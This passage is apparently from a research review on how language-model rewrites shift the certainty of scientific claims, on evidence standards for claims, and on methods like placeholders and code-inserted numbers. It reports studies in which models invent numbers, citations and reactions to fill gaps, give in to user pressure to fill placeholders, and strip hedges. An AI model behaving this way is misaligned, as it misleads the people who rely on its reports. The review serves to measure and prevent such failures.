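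Two PhD students compared the rewrites from the last row of the table with the full papers to find out whether this caution was justified. They agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions. Both judged 13 of these warranted and one unnecessary, and none of the 18 concerned a claim that both thought the paper supported. The automatic tracker had marked 46 claims in the same rewrites as retracted, so the measured retraction rate depends heavily on how retractions are identified.

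The added qualifications did less well. The students judged 60 of them, from three models, and agreed that 36 were redundant (true but adding nothing new for a careful reader), 16 were warranted and three were wrong.

GPT-6 Astra had not seen the rest of the paper, so even a warranted retraction could still be a lucky guess. One paper claimed that lay summaries from the journal *eLife* simplify more than others, and the paper's readability scores confirmed this. GPT-6 Astra, which had not seen those scores, wrote that the evidence did not "establish the degree of simplification". An author should therefore check each retraction against the results before accepting it.

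An AI reviewer is unlikely to object to extra caution in a rewrite. Liao and colleagues had two models score rewrites that addressed reviewers' concerns, then score them again with only the ungrounded qualifications removed. The average score fell by 0.82 points on a ten-point scale. However, four human readers found GPT-6 Astra's defensive versions harder to read than its polished ones.

### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

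One study found mostly increases in certainty, and the other found that claims were softened and retracted. Differences in task, model and prompt could all contribute to the different results.

The same model can raise certainty more often than it lowers it on one task and do the opposite on another. GPT-5.4 was the only model in both studies, and Belem and colleagues tested it on two tasks. It raised certainty in 15.1% of its news rewrites and lowered it in 31.0%. When paraphrasing radiology sentences, it raised certainty in 16.2% and lowered it in only 2.8%.

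Models also differ on the same task. Gemini 3.5 Flash raised certainty in 49.9% of its news rewrites and lowered it in 19.6%, while GPT-5.4 tended to do the opposite. The prompt matters too. GPT-6 Astra softened 9% of claims when asked to polish text and 33% when asked to revise it for peer review.

The studies also measured different things. Liao and colleagues focused on added qualifications and on softened or retracted claims, so their main measures would miss a polished sentence that sounded more certain than the original. Their results therefore don't show that polishing is safe. To test that, researchers would need to give the same models the same texts with both kinds of request, then count the claims that became more certain as well as those that became less certain.

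### Comparing a claim with the paper's evidence

A rewrite that makes a claim sound less certain may be correcting an overstatement. To judge that, a checker needs the evidence as well as both wordings. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that takes a claim from a paper's abstract or introduction, retrieves related sentences, tables and figures from the rest of the paper, and scores how far the claim goes beyond them. The score runs from 0 (no overstatement) to 1 (clear overstatement).

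The researchers built the system from 10,641 claims in 872 machine-learning papers. Eight language models scored each claim, with and without the peer reviewers' comments on the paper. Two people rated 30 claims, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is fairly good for such a subjective task.

In a demonstration, the researchers kept the evidence fixed and varied the wording of one finding about how a model's internal representations of text move during training.

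| Wording | Score |
|---|---|
| "Our observations suggest" that movement toward the origin is one of several processes | 0.1 |
| "We find" that the representations move toward the origin | 0.2 |
| The movement is "consistent" and "clarifies" neglected regions | 0.6 |
| "We formally prove" that the representations converge at the origin | 0.85 |

The last wording scores highest because the paper contains measurements and plots but no proof. The system's scores differ from the reference scores by 0.15 on average, so the gap between 0.1 and 0.2 means little, while the gap between 0.2 and 0.85 is informative.

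The scale measures only overstatement. If GPT-6 Astra retracts a well-supported claim, the new version would probably score close to 0, as if nothing were wrong. The system can also retrieve the wrong evidence, so James and colleagues recommend having a person check claims that score high.

### The decline of hedges in machine-learning abstracts

If many researchers accept rewrites that drop hedges, published papers should contain fewer hedges. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) counted how often ten hedging words, such as "may" and "suggest", appeared in the abstracts of 44,946 papers from four conferences. The rate fell by 22.8% after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Abstracts averaged 177 words, so this is a drop from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. Assertive words such as "prove" and "outperform" stayed at about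 9.3 per 1,000 words.

Jang and colleagues argue that the pattern fits language models removing hedges, because a change in research norms would also have made assertive words more common. But researchers could start avoiding "may" without using "prove" more often. Hedging was also declining before ChatGPT. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) cites a study that found a decline in the journal *Science* between 1997 and 2021.

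Counting hedging words also can't show whether any claim became too strong for its evidence, because papers with better evidence need fewer hedges. The figures are consistent with the distortion that Belem and colleagues measured, but they are weak evidence that language models caused the decline.

### A procedure for comparing source and rewrite

Someone who receives a rewrite should compare it with the source one claim at a time. All the labels in the third step except "added" come from Liao and colleagues.

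1. List the claims in the source, each with its hedges and context, before reading the rewrite. If the source is a paper, use its discussion section as well as its abstract. In six of the eight journals that Thelwall studied, a language model rated the main claim as stronger in the abstract than in the discussion.
2. Start with the hedged claims. Four of the five models in the first study raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific findings.
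3. Find each claim in the rewrite and label it as kept, strengthened, weakened, scoped (limited to the tested conditions), retracted or dropped. Label anything without a counterpart in the source as added.
4. For claims that matter, ask a second person to compare the two wordings without knowing which is the source. If a model does this, run it in both orders and have a person settle any conflict.
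5. Check every change against the evidence. Restore the source's wording unless the evidence supports the new one.
6. After several rounds of editing, compare the final text with the original source.

The labels don't have to be exact. In Liao and colleagues' tests, automatic coders often disagreed about whether a claim was weakened or retracted, but both labels lead to the same check of the evidence.

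Suppose an invented report contains this passage:

> At the two sites with complete logs, false alarms fell by 32% after we raised the threshold. The change may have caused the fall. Operators also responded faster.

A model rewrites it as follows:

> Raising the threshold cut false alarms by 32%, although this does not establish that it would do so during busy periods.

| Claim in the source | In the rewrite | Label | What to do |
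|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms fell by 32% at the two sites with complete logs | the sites are missing | strengthened | restore the sites |
| The higher threshold may have caused the fall | "cut" | strengthened | restore "may", unless other evidence rules out other causes |
| Operators responded faster | missing | dropped | restore it if readers need it |
| none | "does not establish that it would do so during busy periods" | added | check whether the logs cover busy periods, and delete the doubt if they show the same fall |

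The rewrite overstates the cause and adds a doubt that isn't in the source. Counting cautious phrases would miss both changes because each version contains one.

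## How much evidence each kind of claim needs

A rewrite that matches its source exactly can still be unreliable, because the source may have had too little evidence for its claims. The amount of evidence needed depends on the kind of claim, and the table lists the minimum that justifies relying on each kind when the stakes are ordinary.

| Kind of claim | Least evidence needed | What it leaves open |
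|---|---|---|
| Setting | the recorded value and a stated reason for choosing it | whether the value works well |
| Hypothesis | a test that could refute it | whether it is true |
| Inference | the findings it rests on and the reasoning that connects them | whether another explanation fits them as well |
| Measured result | a traceable run, its uncertainty, and how the writer chose which runs to report | what caused the result |
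| Figure from a source | a passage that gives the same figure for the same quantity | whether the source is right |
| Cause | a design that can separate the cause from other explanations, and the assumptions behind it | whether the effect occurs elsewhere |

A writer can give a weak reason for a setting. "We kept the supplier's default" is enough to explain a threshold of 0.85, and readers can tell from it that nobody tested the value. A writer who relies on a hypothesis is only treating it as worth testing. "Operators had been overloaded" is worth testing once the writer defines overload, for example as more than 30 alerts an hour, because someone could then check the shift logs and find fewer.

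### Recording how far a claim has got

The evidence for a claim changes over time. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, propose that AI research systems store a status with each claim. The status shows whether the claim is speculative, is supported by observational data, has survived a limited intervention, has been independently replicated, or holds only within a stated range of conditions. Claims with greater consequences need more evidence. A speculative idea can stay in the system's memory, but a claim that would change laboratory practice needs stronger and more independent tests.

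These statuses don't form a simple ranking. Suppose false alarms fell at two sites after each raised its threshold, but both sites also replaced faulty sensors that month. The second site replicates the first site's result, but the new sensors could explain the drop at both. Yang and colleagues therefore want reports to state what differed between two tests, such as the data, instrument or analysis, instead of just counting the tests. Two AI reviewers built on the same model, for example, are only partly independent. Where feasible, researchers should also record predictions before the results arrive, so that readers can tell them from explanations found afterwards.

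### The alert-threshold sentence in three states of evidence

The invented sentence was "Raising the alert threshold to 0.85 cut false alarms by 32% (p below 0.01) because operators had been overloaded." The table shows what a writer could keep of its six claims with each of three sets of records. None of the sets covers the operators' workload.

| Claim | Only a record of the change | Counts from before and after | Both thresholds applied to the same readings |
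|---|---|---|---|
| Someone raised the threshold to 0.85 | keep | keep | keep |
| False alarms fell by 32% | remove | keep, with counts and interval | keep, as a difference between thresholds |
| p was below 0.01 | remove | replace with the correct value, about 0.07 | remove |
| The higher threshold caused the fall | hypothesis | hypothesis | keep, for these readings |
| Operators had been overloaded | hypothesis | hypothesis | hypothesis |
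| Overload explains the fall | remove | hypothesis | remove |

With only a record of the change, the writer could say:

> On 3 June we raised the alert threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 because operators had asked for fewer alerts. We expect fewer false alarms but have not counted them. We suspect that operators were overloaded, and we could check this against the shift logs.

With counts from the months before and after, the writer could report the fall:

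> After we raised the alert threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, false alarms fell 32%, from 50 to 34 per 1,000 readings (95% interval from a 56% fall to a 4% rise, p about 0.07). We compared only two months, and other changes between them may explain the fall. We suspect that operators had been overloaded and that this contributed, but we have no workload records.

If the team stored the readings, it can apply both thresholds to the same month:

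> We applied the old threshold, 0.80, and the new one, 0.85, to the same 1,000 readings. Raising the threshold cut false alarms on these readings from 50 to 34, a 32% reduction (95% interval for similar readings: 21% to 46%).

The last two versions give the same counts, but the last one supports the causal verb because only the threshold differed. A quieter month can't explain the fall. The comparison assumes that the threshold doesn't affect the readings and that whoever judged which alerts were false ignored the threshold. The interval also assumes that the false alarms are independent.

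A p-value would add nothing here, because raising the threshold can't produce more alerts from the same readings. Overloaded operators aren't needed to explain the fall either. The team should still count the real faults that each threshold misses, because a threshold high enough to stop all alerts would remove every false alarm but also miss every real fault.

### The standards behind these requirements

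The requirement for sourced figures follows a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources. Hannah Rashkin and colleagues described it in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2023) as a way to evaluate text that models write from given documents. An annotator first checks that a statement is understandable in context, then asks whether a reader would accept it with "According to this source" in front. The statement "False alarms fell by 32%" fails the second check if the source reports a 32% fall in all alarms.

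A statement can pass this test even if its source is wrong. For example, a model could put an invented figure into a memo and cite the memo in its next report. *Use of AI by Authors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), rules out one form of this by barring authors from citing AI-generated material as a primary source. Many medical journals follow ICMJE's recommendations.

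Medical guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate how certain they are about an effect. A panel considers all the studies of one outcome together and rates the certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. In the usual scheme, randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. The panel lowers the rating for risk of bias, inconsistency, indirect evidence, imprecision or publication bias. It can raise the rating if the effect is very large or grows with the dose, or if the likely confounding would have hidden the effect.

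On this scale, the before-and-after comparison would start at low certainty and probably fall to very low, because its interval includes a rise in false alarms. GRADE is poorly suited to a single run, because a panel needs several studies to judge inconsistency or publication bias. It also has no natural starting level for the comparison on identical readings, which is neither a trial nor an ordinary observational study. Nor is it designed to detect a number copied from the wrong row of a log.

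In a 1965 lecture, the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill listed nine considerations for deciding whether an association in occupational medicine is causal: strength, consistency, specificity, timing, a dose gradient, plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, experiment and analogy. He meant them for associations that chance could hardly explain, and he warned against using them as hard rules.

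Some of Hill's considerations suit the alert example well. The case for a causal effect would be stronger if false alarms fell further at 0.90 and rose again when the team restored 0.80. Plausibility is the least useful consideration for machine-written text, because a language model can supply a plausible mechanism for almost any association. In *Integrating Hill's classical considerations with modern causal inference methods in observational studies*, Banegas and Muñoz-Laguna consider Hill's list more intuitive than modern methods, which can be hard to master. They combine the two in a framework of questions covering six domains.

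TARGET is the newest of these standards, dated 3 September 2025 in CAUSALab's *TARGET 2025 Guidelines Published in JAMA*. It covers observational studies that imitate a "target trial", the randomised experiment the researchers would have run if they could. According to *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, the checklist has 21 items. Researchers should identify the study as an observational emulation, summarise the causal question, and specify the target trial's protocol, including the effect they want to estimate, the assumptions and the analysis plan.

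Writing out the protocol helps because many errors come from the study's design. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a review of 200 observational drug studies in which 70% had at least one bias introduced by the investigators' design. In the alert example, a team might add a sensor to the new-threshold group only after a month without faults, then count that month in the group's favour. A protocol that specifies when counting starts would expose the mistake.

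TARGET is for interventions assigned to individuals, with adjustment for differences at the start, so it fits badly when a whole site changes its threshold on one day. Completing its checklist doesn't show that a result is right, and *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* warns against using TARGET to judge a study's quality or risk of bias. Lumbard (2025) announced in *Raising the bar for causal inference* that *PLOS Medicine* asks new submissions of this type to follow TARGET.

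### The dispute over causal words

Medical journals disagree about whether researchers may use causal words without a randomised trial. In 2024, JAMA's instructions reserved such words, including "effect" and "efficacy", for randomised trials. A manuscript editor describes constantly editing these words out of reports of other studies in AMA Style Insider's *The Use of Cause-and-Effect Language in the JAMA Network Journals*. The editor explains that trials treat participants in controlled, standardised and closely monitored settings. The rule is easy to enforce because an editor needs to know only the study's design.

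Some of the criticism of the rule came from JAMA's own editors. In *Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies*, Dahabreh, a statistical editor, and Bibbins-Domingo, the editor in chief, quote the instructions and argue for replacing them. They accept that observational studies are more speculative, other things being equal, because such studies depend on assumptions that the data alone usually can't test. But they argue that the ban makes those assumptions harder to criticise. If a paper claims only an association, a reviewer has little reason to object that something else caused it.

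They also point out that randomisation isn't sufficient. A trial in which many participants drop out may give a poor estimate of the effect, yet the rule would still allow causal words. They would have editors ask six questions:

1. What is the causal question?
2. What quantity would answer it?
3. What is the study design?
4. What causal assumptions do the researchers make?
5. How can the data answer the question, in principle and in practice?
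6. Is a causal interpretation tenable?

A paper's methods can show that the researchers are asking a causal question, even if they only write that one thing "predicts" another. Bailey and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict health from happiness doesn't need to worry about confounding. Researchers who adjust for confounders are therefore often interested in a cause.

Feeney, Islam and Kurth write in their 2026 editorial, *Improving causal inference research in general medical journals*, that *The BMJ* decides on causal wording case by case. They endorse the journal's *How and when to use causal and associational language* (2026), which recommends that researchers with a causal question give a causal answer and state its assumptions. Researchers should also distinguish the true effect from the number they calculated, since the two match only if the assumptions hold.

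The best evidence that "association" is not a neutral word comes from *Causal and associational language in observational health research*, by Noah Haber and colleagues. They reviewed 1,170 studies that did not use random assignment. The main linking word was "associate" in 45.7% of the abstracts and "cause" in only 0.8%. When 47 reviewers rated the words out of context, 26 (55%) thought "associate" implied at least some causation. Reviewers also found some causal implication in 78.6% of the sentences that used the word.

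With so few reviewers, the 95% interval for the 55% runs from 41% to 69%, so the true share among similar readers could be below half. The reviewers were probably also more interested in causal language than most readers, and they often disagreed about whole sentences. But Stovitz, Shrier and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating research findings*, found something similar with other words: many participants saw little causal difference between "predicts", "increased with" and "affects". Participants' answers were also associated with what they already believed about the subject. That study used a convenience sample and only three scenarios.

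Wording may matter despite these results. When Isch and colleagues rewrote causal abstracts in associational language, fewer people summarised them causally, though about half still did. Neither Haber's study nor Stovitz's tested whether openly causal wording with stated assumptions would help readers more.

A recommendation can signal a hidden causal claim. About a third of the abstracts in Haber's review recommended an action, and in 44.5% of those, the recommendation implied a stronger causal claim than the finding did. If a report says a higher threshold "was associated with" fewer false alarms and then advises every site to raise its threshold, that advice needs causal evidence.

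A causal claim that states its assumptions can still be uninformative, because anyone can add "assuming no confounding" to a sentence, and a language model can do so every time. The assumption should be specific, and the writer should give a reason to believe it. For example, a reader can check the maintenance log if the writer says, "We assume that nothing else affecting false alarms changed in June; the maintenance log lists no other work."

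### Whether machine-written text should meet a higher standard

ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* warns that AI can produce authoritative-sounding text that is incorrect, incomplete or biased. Readers therefore can't treat fluency as a sign of care. ICMJE also doesn't allow chatbots as authors because they can't take responsibility for their work.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty is even more crucial for Claude than for a person, because people need to be able to trust AI systems as they become more capable and influential. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*.

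A model that writes many more claims than a person can leave more errors, even if each claim is less likely to be wrong. A person who writes 100 claims and gets 10% wrong leaves 10 errors, while a model that writes 2,000 and gets 2% wrong leaves 40. This is a reason to check more of the model's claims in total.

The argument for equal treatment is that a claim's truth doesn't depend on who wrote it, and that people also choose words for reasons other than evidence. In *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?*, Wang and Yu (2026) analysed over 90,000 abstracts and found more causal language where the last author was a man or the authors came from countries with a stronger preference for certainty. The coefficients in an earlier version of the study imply that the odds of causal wording were about 1.8 times as high for authors in Italy as for authors in the United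 States, after adjustment for topic, journal and study design but not for the strength of the evidence.

The two positions conflict less once the reader separates the evidence a claim needs from the trust it gets without evidence. If the log is available and shows a fall of 32%, it supports the claim equally well whoever wrote the sentence. If the log is missing, authorship matters, because a named engineer may remember the count and has a reputation to lose, while a model may have had no basis for the figure. The table of minimum evidence can therefore apply to both, but readers should be less willing to waive its requirements for machine-written text. A person who has checked and signed the text is accountable for it in the usual way.

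### How the stakes change the bar

Hill ended his lecture by discussing the consequences of being wrong. He would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, because a mistake would do little harm. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or foods they liked.

The rule for guessing on a test that penalizes wrong answers applies here too. Suppose relying on a false claim does L times as much harm as relying on a true one does good. Relying on the claim unchecked is then worthwhile only if its chance of being true exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% when the harm equals the benefit, 75% when it is three times the benefit, and 90% when it is nine times. In the small Kosmos evaluation, experts judged about 86% of the statements from data analysis accurate and 58% of those that interpreted results. At those rates, a reader could rely on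 both kinds when the harm equals the benefit, only on the data analysis statements when it is three times as large, and on neither when it is nine times as large.

Even a claim well above the bar can be worth checking. If a claim has an 86% chance of being true and a mistake would waste 90 hours, the expected loss is about 13 hours, so a two-hour check that would catch the mistake is worth doing. The harm from a mistake also depends on how easily someone can undo the decision. If a team sets an alert threshold wrongly, it can reset the threshold the next day but can't undo a fault that the system missed overnight.

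A claim that fails a check may still be true. The automatic checker that traced numbers to agents' files missed most of the traceable ones. A failed search should lower a reader's confidence more when the search is more likely to find evidence that exists. Suppose 75% of the numbers in a set of reports are traceable, and a search wrongly accepts 3% of the others. If it finds 35% of the traceable numbers, a number it doesn't find still has a 67% chance of being traceable. If it finds 95%, the chance falls to 13%.

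A reader who can't verify a claim should not rely on it, but should not assert the opposite either. For example, a reader who checks a claim that false alarms fell, and finds no count of them, can report that no count was found. Saying that false alarms did not fall would be a new claim that needs its own evidence.

### What developers, journals and consumer law require

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version lists avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the harm from mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The question "Why did the new threshold cut false alarms?" contains an unsupported premise if nobody has counted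 the false alarms.

Anthropic's constitution, as quoted in Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character*, asks Claude to be truthful and calibrated. Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and its uncertainty should be based on evidence and sound reasoning. The truthfulness requirement is weaker than the table's, because it permits a figure that Claude believes but no record supports. The constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec describe intended behaviour and don't guarantee that any particular sentence is accurate. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target and says that its models don't yet follow it perfectly.

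Journals hold human authors responsible for AI-written text they submit. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. Authors must disclose how they used AI, review the output and give full citations for quoted material. Failing to disclose may count as misconduct. Under the policy the JAMA journals updated in August, authors are responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit, whether a person or an AI wrote it (NISO, *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors*, 2026). RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) lists some stricter rules, including a ban on using AI to generate references.

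Consumer law comes closest to setting a standard of evidence for single claims, though mainly for claims that businesses make to consumers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. An advertiser who only guesses breaks this rule even if the claim turns out to be correct. How much evidence an advertiser needs depends partly on the harm a false claim would do and on the cost of getting evidence. If an advertisement says "tests show", the company must have those tests.

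In 2025, the FTC applied the rule to a specific number in a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The company had advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC said independent tests on general content found 53%. The resulting order bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive provides for courts or authorities to demand evidence for a trader's factual claims, and to treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. This can put the burden of proof on the trader.

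Businesses can also be liable for what their chatbots write. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or the chatbot.

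## Making a model mark missing evidence instead of filling it in

When a model has no evidence for something it has to report, it should leave a visible gap. Roig's trap questions tested this with documents. A user can run the same test with a table of results by asking for a quantity that the table doesn't contain.

### Asking for a number that the data lack

Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) ran this test on two OpenAI models in *Paper Pilot*. Paper Pilot is a set of rules and human approval steps for writing scientific papers with a language model. Each model received a small table of results, for example on flood mapping, and had to write a Results section with five findings. Two of the findings required information missing from the table, such as a p-value or a processing time. For half of the drafts, the model had no rules about evidence, while for the other half it had to use only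 the supplied data and put a placeholder for anything missing.

| Model | Evidence rules | Gaps filled with an invented number | Gaps marked with a placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | no | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| gpt-4o-mini | yes | 16 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
| gpt-5.2 | no | 22 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| gpt-5.2 | yes | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

A program scored the drafts by comparing each number with the supplied values and simple calculations from them. It found only nine invented numbers in all the drafts gpt-4o-mini wrote with the rules, although 16 gaps supposedly contained one. The model may have filled some gaps with a real value from elsewhere in the table, which would be misattribution.

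Jha and colleagues made up the tables themselves and call these results preliminary. Both models now have successors.

The rules had a similar effect on citations. The researchers supplied four real papers and asked for a review of six subtopics with at least one citation for each, but the papers covered only four of the subtopics. Without the rules, neither model marked any of the 90 gaps. The smaller model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote about the subtopics the papers didn't cover without citing anything. GPT-5.2 fabricated 34 of its 135 citations (25%), mostly by giving a real paper's identifier with the wrong authors or year. With the rules, the models fabricated none of their 168 citations and marked 88 of the 90 gaps.

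The rules worked less well for revision. The researchers asked the models to make approved paragraphs "more polished and compelling". Without the rules, all 45 revisions added an unsupported number, added a superlative or removed a hedge. With the rules, 28 of 45 still did. The models stopped adding superlatives, but they removed 40 hedges, compared with 151 without the rules.

In a further test on citations, a user responded to the placeholders by insisting that the editor wanted real citations. The smaller model then filled 26 of 36 gaps (72%), while GPT-5.2 filled 2 of 24 (8%) and otherwise asked for suitable papers. It is therefore safer to supply the evidence or delete the claim than to press the model to replace a placeholder, which may lead it to fabricate evidence.

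### Tests on newer models

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models saw a social media post with 12,400 likes but none of the replies, and had to report how people had reacted. They answered either in prose or by filling in a machine-readable form. The table shows how often they invented a reaction.

| Model | Prose | Form with an "insufficient evidence" option | Form without that option |
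|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 saw the same post each time, so only the form can explain the jump from 2% to 100%. Telling it not to infer people's feelings made no difference when the form required an answer. Haiku scored 0% in the last column because it refused to fill in the form at all, and Opus refused in 39 of 53 attempts.

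The type of field also mattered. In a second test, GPT-5.5 had to describe a customer call that nobody had transcribed. It invented the customer's mood in all 20 cases because it had to choose from a fixed list, but in the free-text field for a quotation, it wrote that none was available. A report template with a compulsory p-value column could lead a model to invent values in the same way, so every required field needs an option for missing evidence. That option wasn't enough for Sonnet and the open-weight models.

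A one-sentence instruction can greatly reduce unsupported claims in prose answers. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked models three-part questions about reference material that often covered only one or two of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. When the prompt also told them to answer only from the material and say what it didn't cover, the rates fell to 0% and 6%.

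Most of the remaining errors overstated the material. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". The measured rate of such errors depended on the judge. On covered parts, 2% of Haiku's answers contained an unsupported addition when Haiku itself was the judge, compared with 17% when the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 was. As in the Paper Pilot revisions, the instruction was more reliable at stopping models from filling gaps than at stopping them from overstating the evidence they had.

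None of these tests included a GPT-6 model.

### Working methods

The Paper Pilot rules combine several methods that prevent different failures. Inserting numbers by code comes from other systems.

| Method | Failure it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the model to supplied sources | facts and citations from memory | a supplied source may be wrong |
| Tag each claim and name its evidence | hypotheses that look like findings | the model may choose the wrong tag |
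| Require a placeholder for missing evidence | guesses that fill a gap | the model may mark a gap where evidence exists |
| Let code insert numbers from result files | invented and mistyped values | the model may choose the wrong result |
| Lock approved claims during revision | new claims and lost hedges | a check of the numbers alone misses changed wording |

Restricting the sources doesn't make a model check whether they are true. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a model correctly declined to calculate a total when the problem gave no price. When the question itself supplied an invented price of $3, the model used it without comment and answered $42. Models sometimes attributed invented figures to the passage they had read. A user who fills a placeholder with a guess may therefore get a confident report based on that guess.

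A tag is more useful if it shows where the evidence is. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) describes two agents that wrote the source file and job number beside every number they reported. Several values were spot-checked, and they matched the files. Readers can open the named file to check a number, which they can't do if the tag is only "fact".

The user can keep the model from typing numbers by having it write the name of a result, which a program then replaces with the value. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) introduced a version of this method in which the text refers to fields in the supplied data. In its evaluation, the references appeared to make text easier to verify without lowering its quality.

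*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that stores every value from its experiments in a list that the writing agent can read but not change. Code builds the tables from this list. After the agent writes the paper, another program looks up each number in the list under the experimental condition it is supposed to describe. If a number in the abstract or results has no match, the system rejects the paper. Elsewhere, it replaces the unmatched number with a placeholder. Matching by condition matters because most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found were in the agents' files but described something else.

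The check should also cover omissions, since a model can leave out an inconvenient result. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), every number in the typeset paper had to appear in the verified source, and every headline result in the source had to appear in the paper.

Correct numbers don't guarantee a correct analysis. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can link each number in a paper to the lines of code that produced it. The system wrote ten papers from two public datasets. The tables matched the results in all ten, but two papers had fundamental mistakes in the analysis or interpretation. The links help readers find such mistakes by leading them to the code.

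### A short template

The template below combines the five methods. Nobody has tested this exact wording.

> 1. Use only the attached files. Do not add facts, numbers or references from memory.
> 2. Begin each claim with one tag: SETTING, OWN FINDING, SOURCE FINDING, INFERENCE or HYPOTHESIS.
> 3. After each setting or finding, name the file and the row or passage that supports it.
> 4. Write the name of each result in braces, such as {alarms_after}, instead of typing its value.
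> 5. If the files lack something, write "MISSING:" and say what evidence would fill the gap. Leave a gap rather than make an unsupported claim.
> 6. When you revise, keep the numbers, hedges and limits of approved claims. List every claim you changed.

The fourth rule needs a small program that replaces each name with its value and stops if the name isn't in the result file. The fifth rule allows gaps because models may have learned from accuracy scoring to guess rather than give no answer.

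For the alert-threshold example, a model that follows the template might write:

> SETTING: We raised the alert threshold from {old_threshold} to {new_threshold} (change record, 3 June).
>
> OWN FINDING: False alarms fell from {alarms_before} to {alarms_after} per 1,000 readings (monthly counts, rows 5 and 6).
>
> HYPOTHESIS: The higher threshold caused the fall.
>
> MISSING: We have no workload records to show whether operators were overloaded.

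The tags and field names are for the person checking the draft. An editor can remove the tags from the final version, as long as the wording still shows which claims are hypotheses.

### Linking claims to passages, code and experiments

In long projects, a claim can also lose its support when the work departs from its plan. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents XCIENTIST, a research system that links each claim to source passages, code and experiments. The paper defines claim drift as an unresolved mismatch between a claim the system accepts as supported and the evidence it cites for that claim.

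In one of XCIENTIST's own projects, the plan was to improve a traffic forecasting model by adding corrections to its predictions, but the first version replaced the model instead. If XCIENTIST had reported that version's score as the effect of the corrections, the claim would have drifted. A plan can change without drift if the description and conclusions change with it.

Wang and colleagues audited XCIENTIST and three other systems on three research tasks. They checked whether cited sources supported the ideas, whether the code implemented them, and whether the experiments supported the conclusions. Their main measure was

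audit claim drift rate = (drifted claims + unverifiable claims) / all claims checked

XCIENTIST had the lowest rate in all nine comparisons. Its rate was between 3.6% and 16.7%, depending on the task and the type of link, while the other systems' rates were between 10% and 100%. But the measure counts missing records as well as confirmed mismatches. Adding up the published counts separates the two.

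| System | Links checked | Mismatches confirmed in the audit | Unverifiable in the audit | Further mismatches after a wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 1 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 8 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 10 |
| AI Scientist V2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 16 |

In the original audit, XCIENTIST and EvoScientist both had confirmed mismatches in just under 1% of links, so XCIENTIST's advantage over EvoScientist came entirely from better records. GPT-6 Astra then searched more widely for evidence on the unverifiable links. Including the mismatches it found, the total mismatch rate was about 1% for XCIENTIST and 8% to 19% for the others. The search also found support for 135 of the 198 unverifiable links, so most of them were sound.

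The systems made different claims, and the audit covered only three tasks, so the gap may not hold elsewhere. XCIENTIST's developers also ran the audit. When people reviewed 20 of the links with access to extra evidence, they changed six of the labels. The study didn't test XCIENTIST's components separately, so it can't show which of them caused the gap.

### Training models to admit gaps

Developers can also train a model to stop when information is missing. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on maths problems, half of which lacked a necessary number. A model earned a reward for pointing out the gap, and a larger one for doing so early. It then received the missing number and could earn a further reward by solving the problem. It lost points if it asked for information it didn't need.

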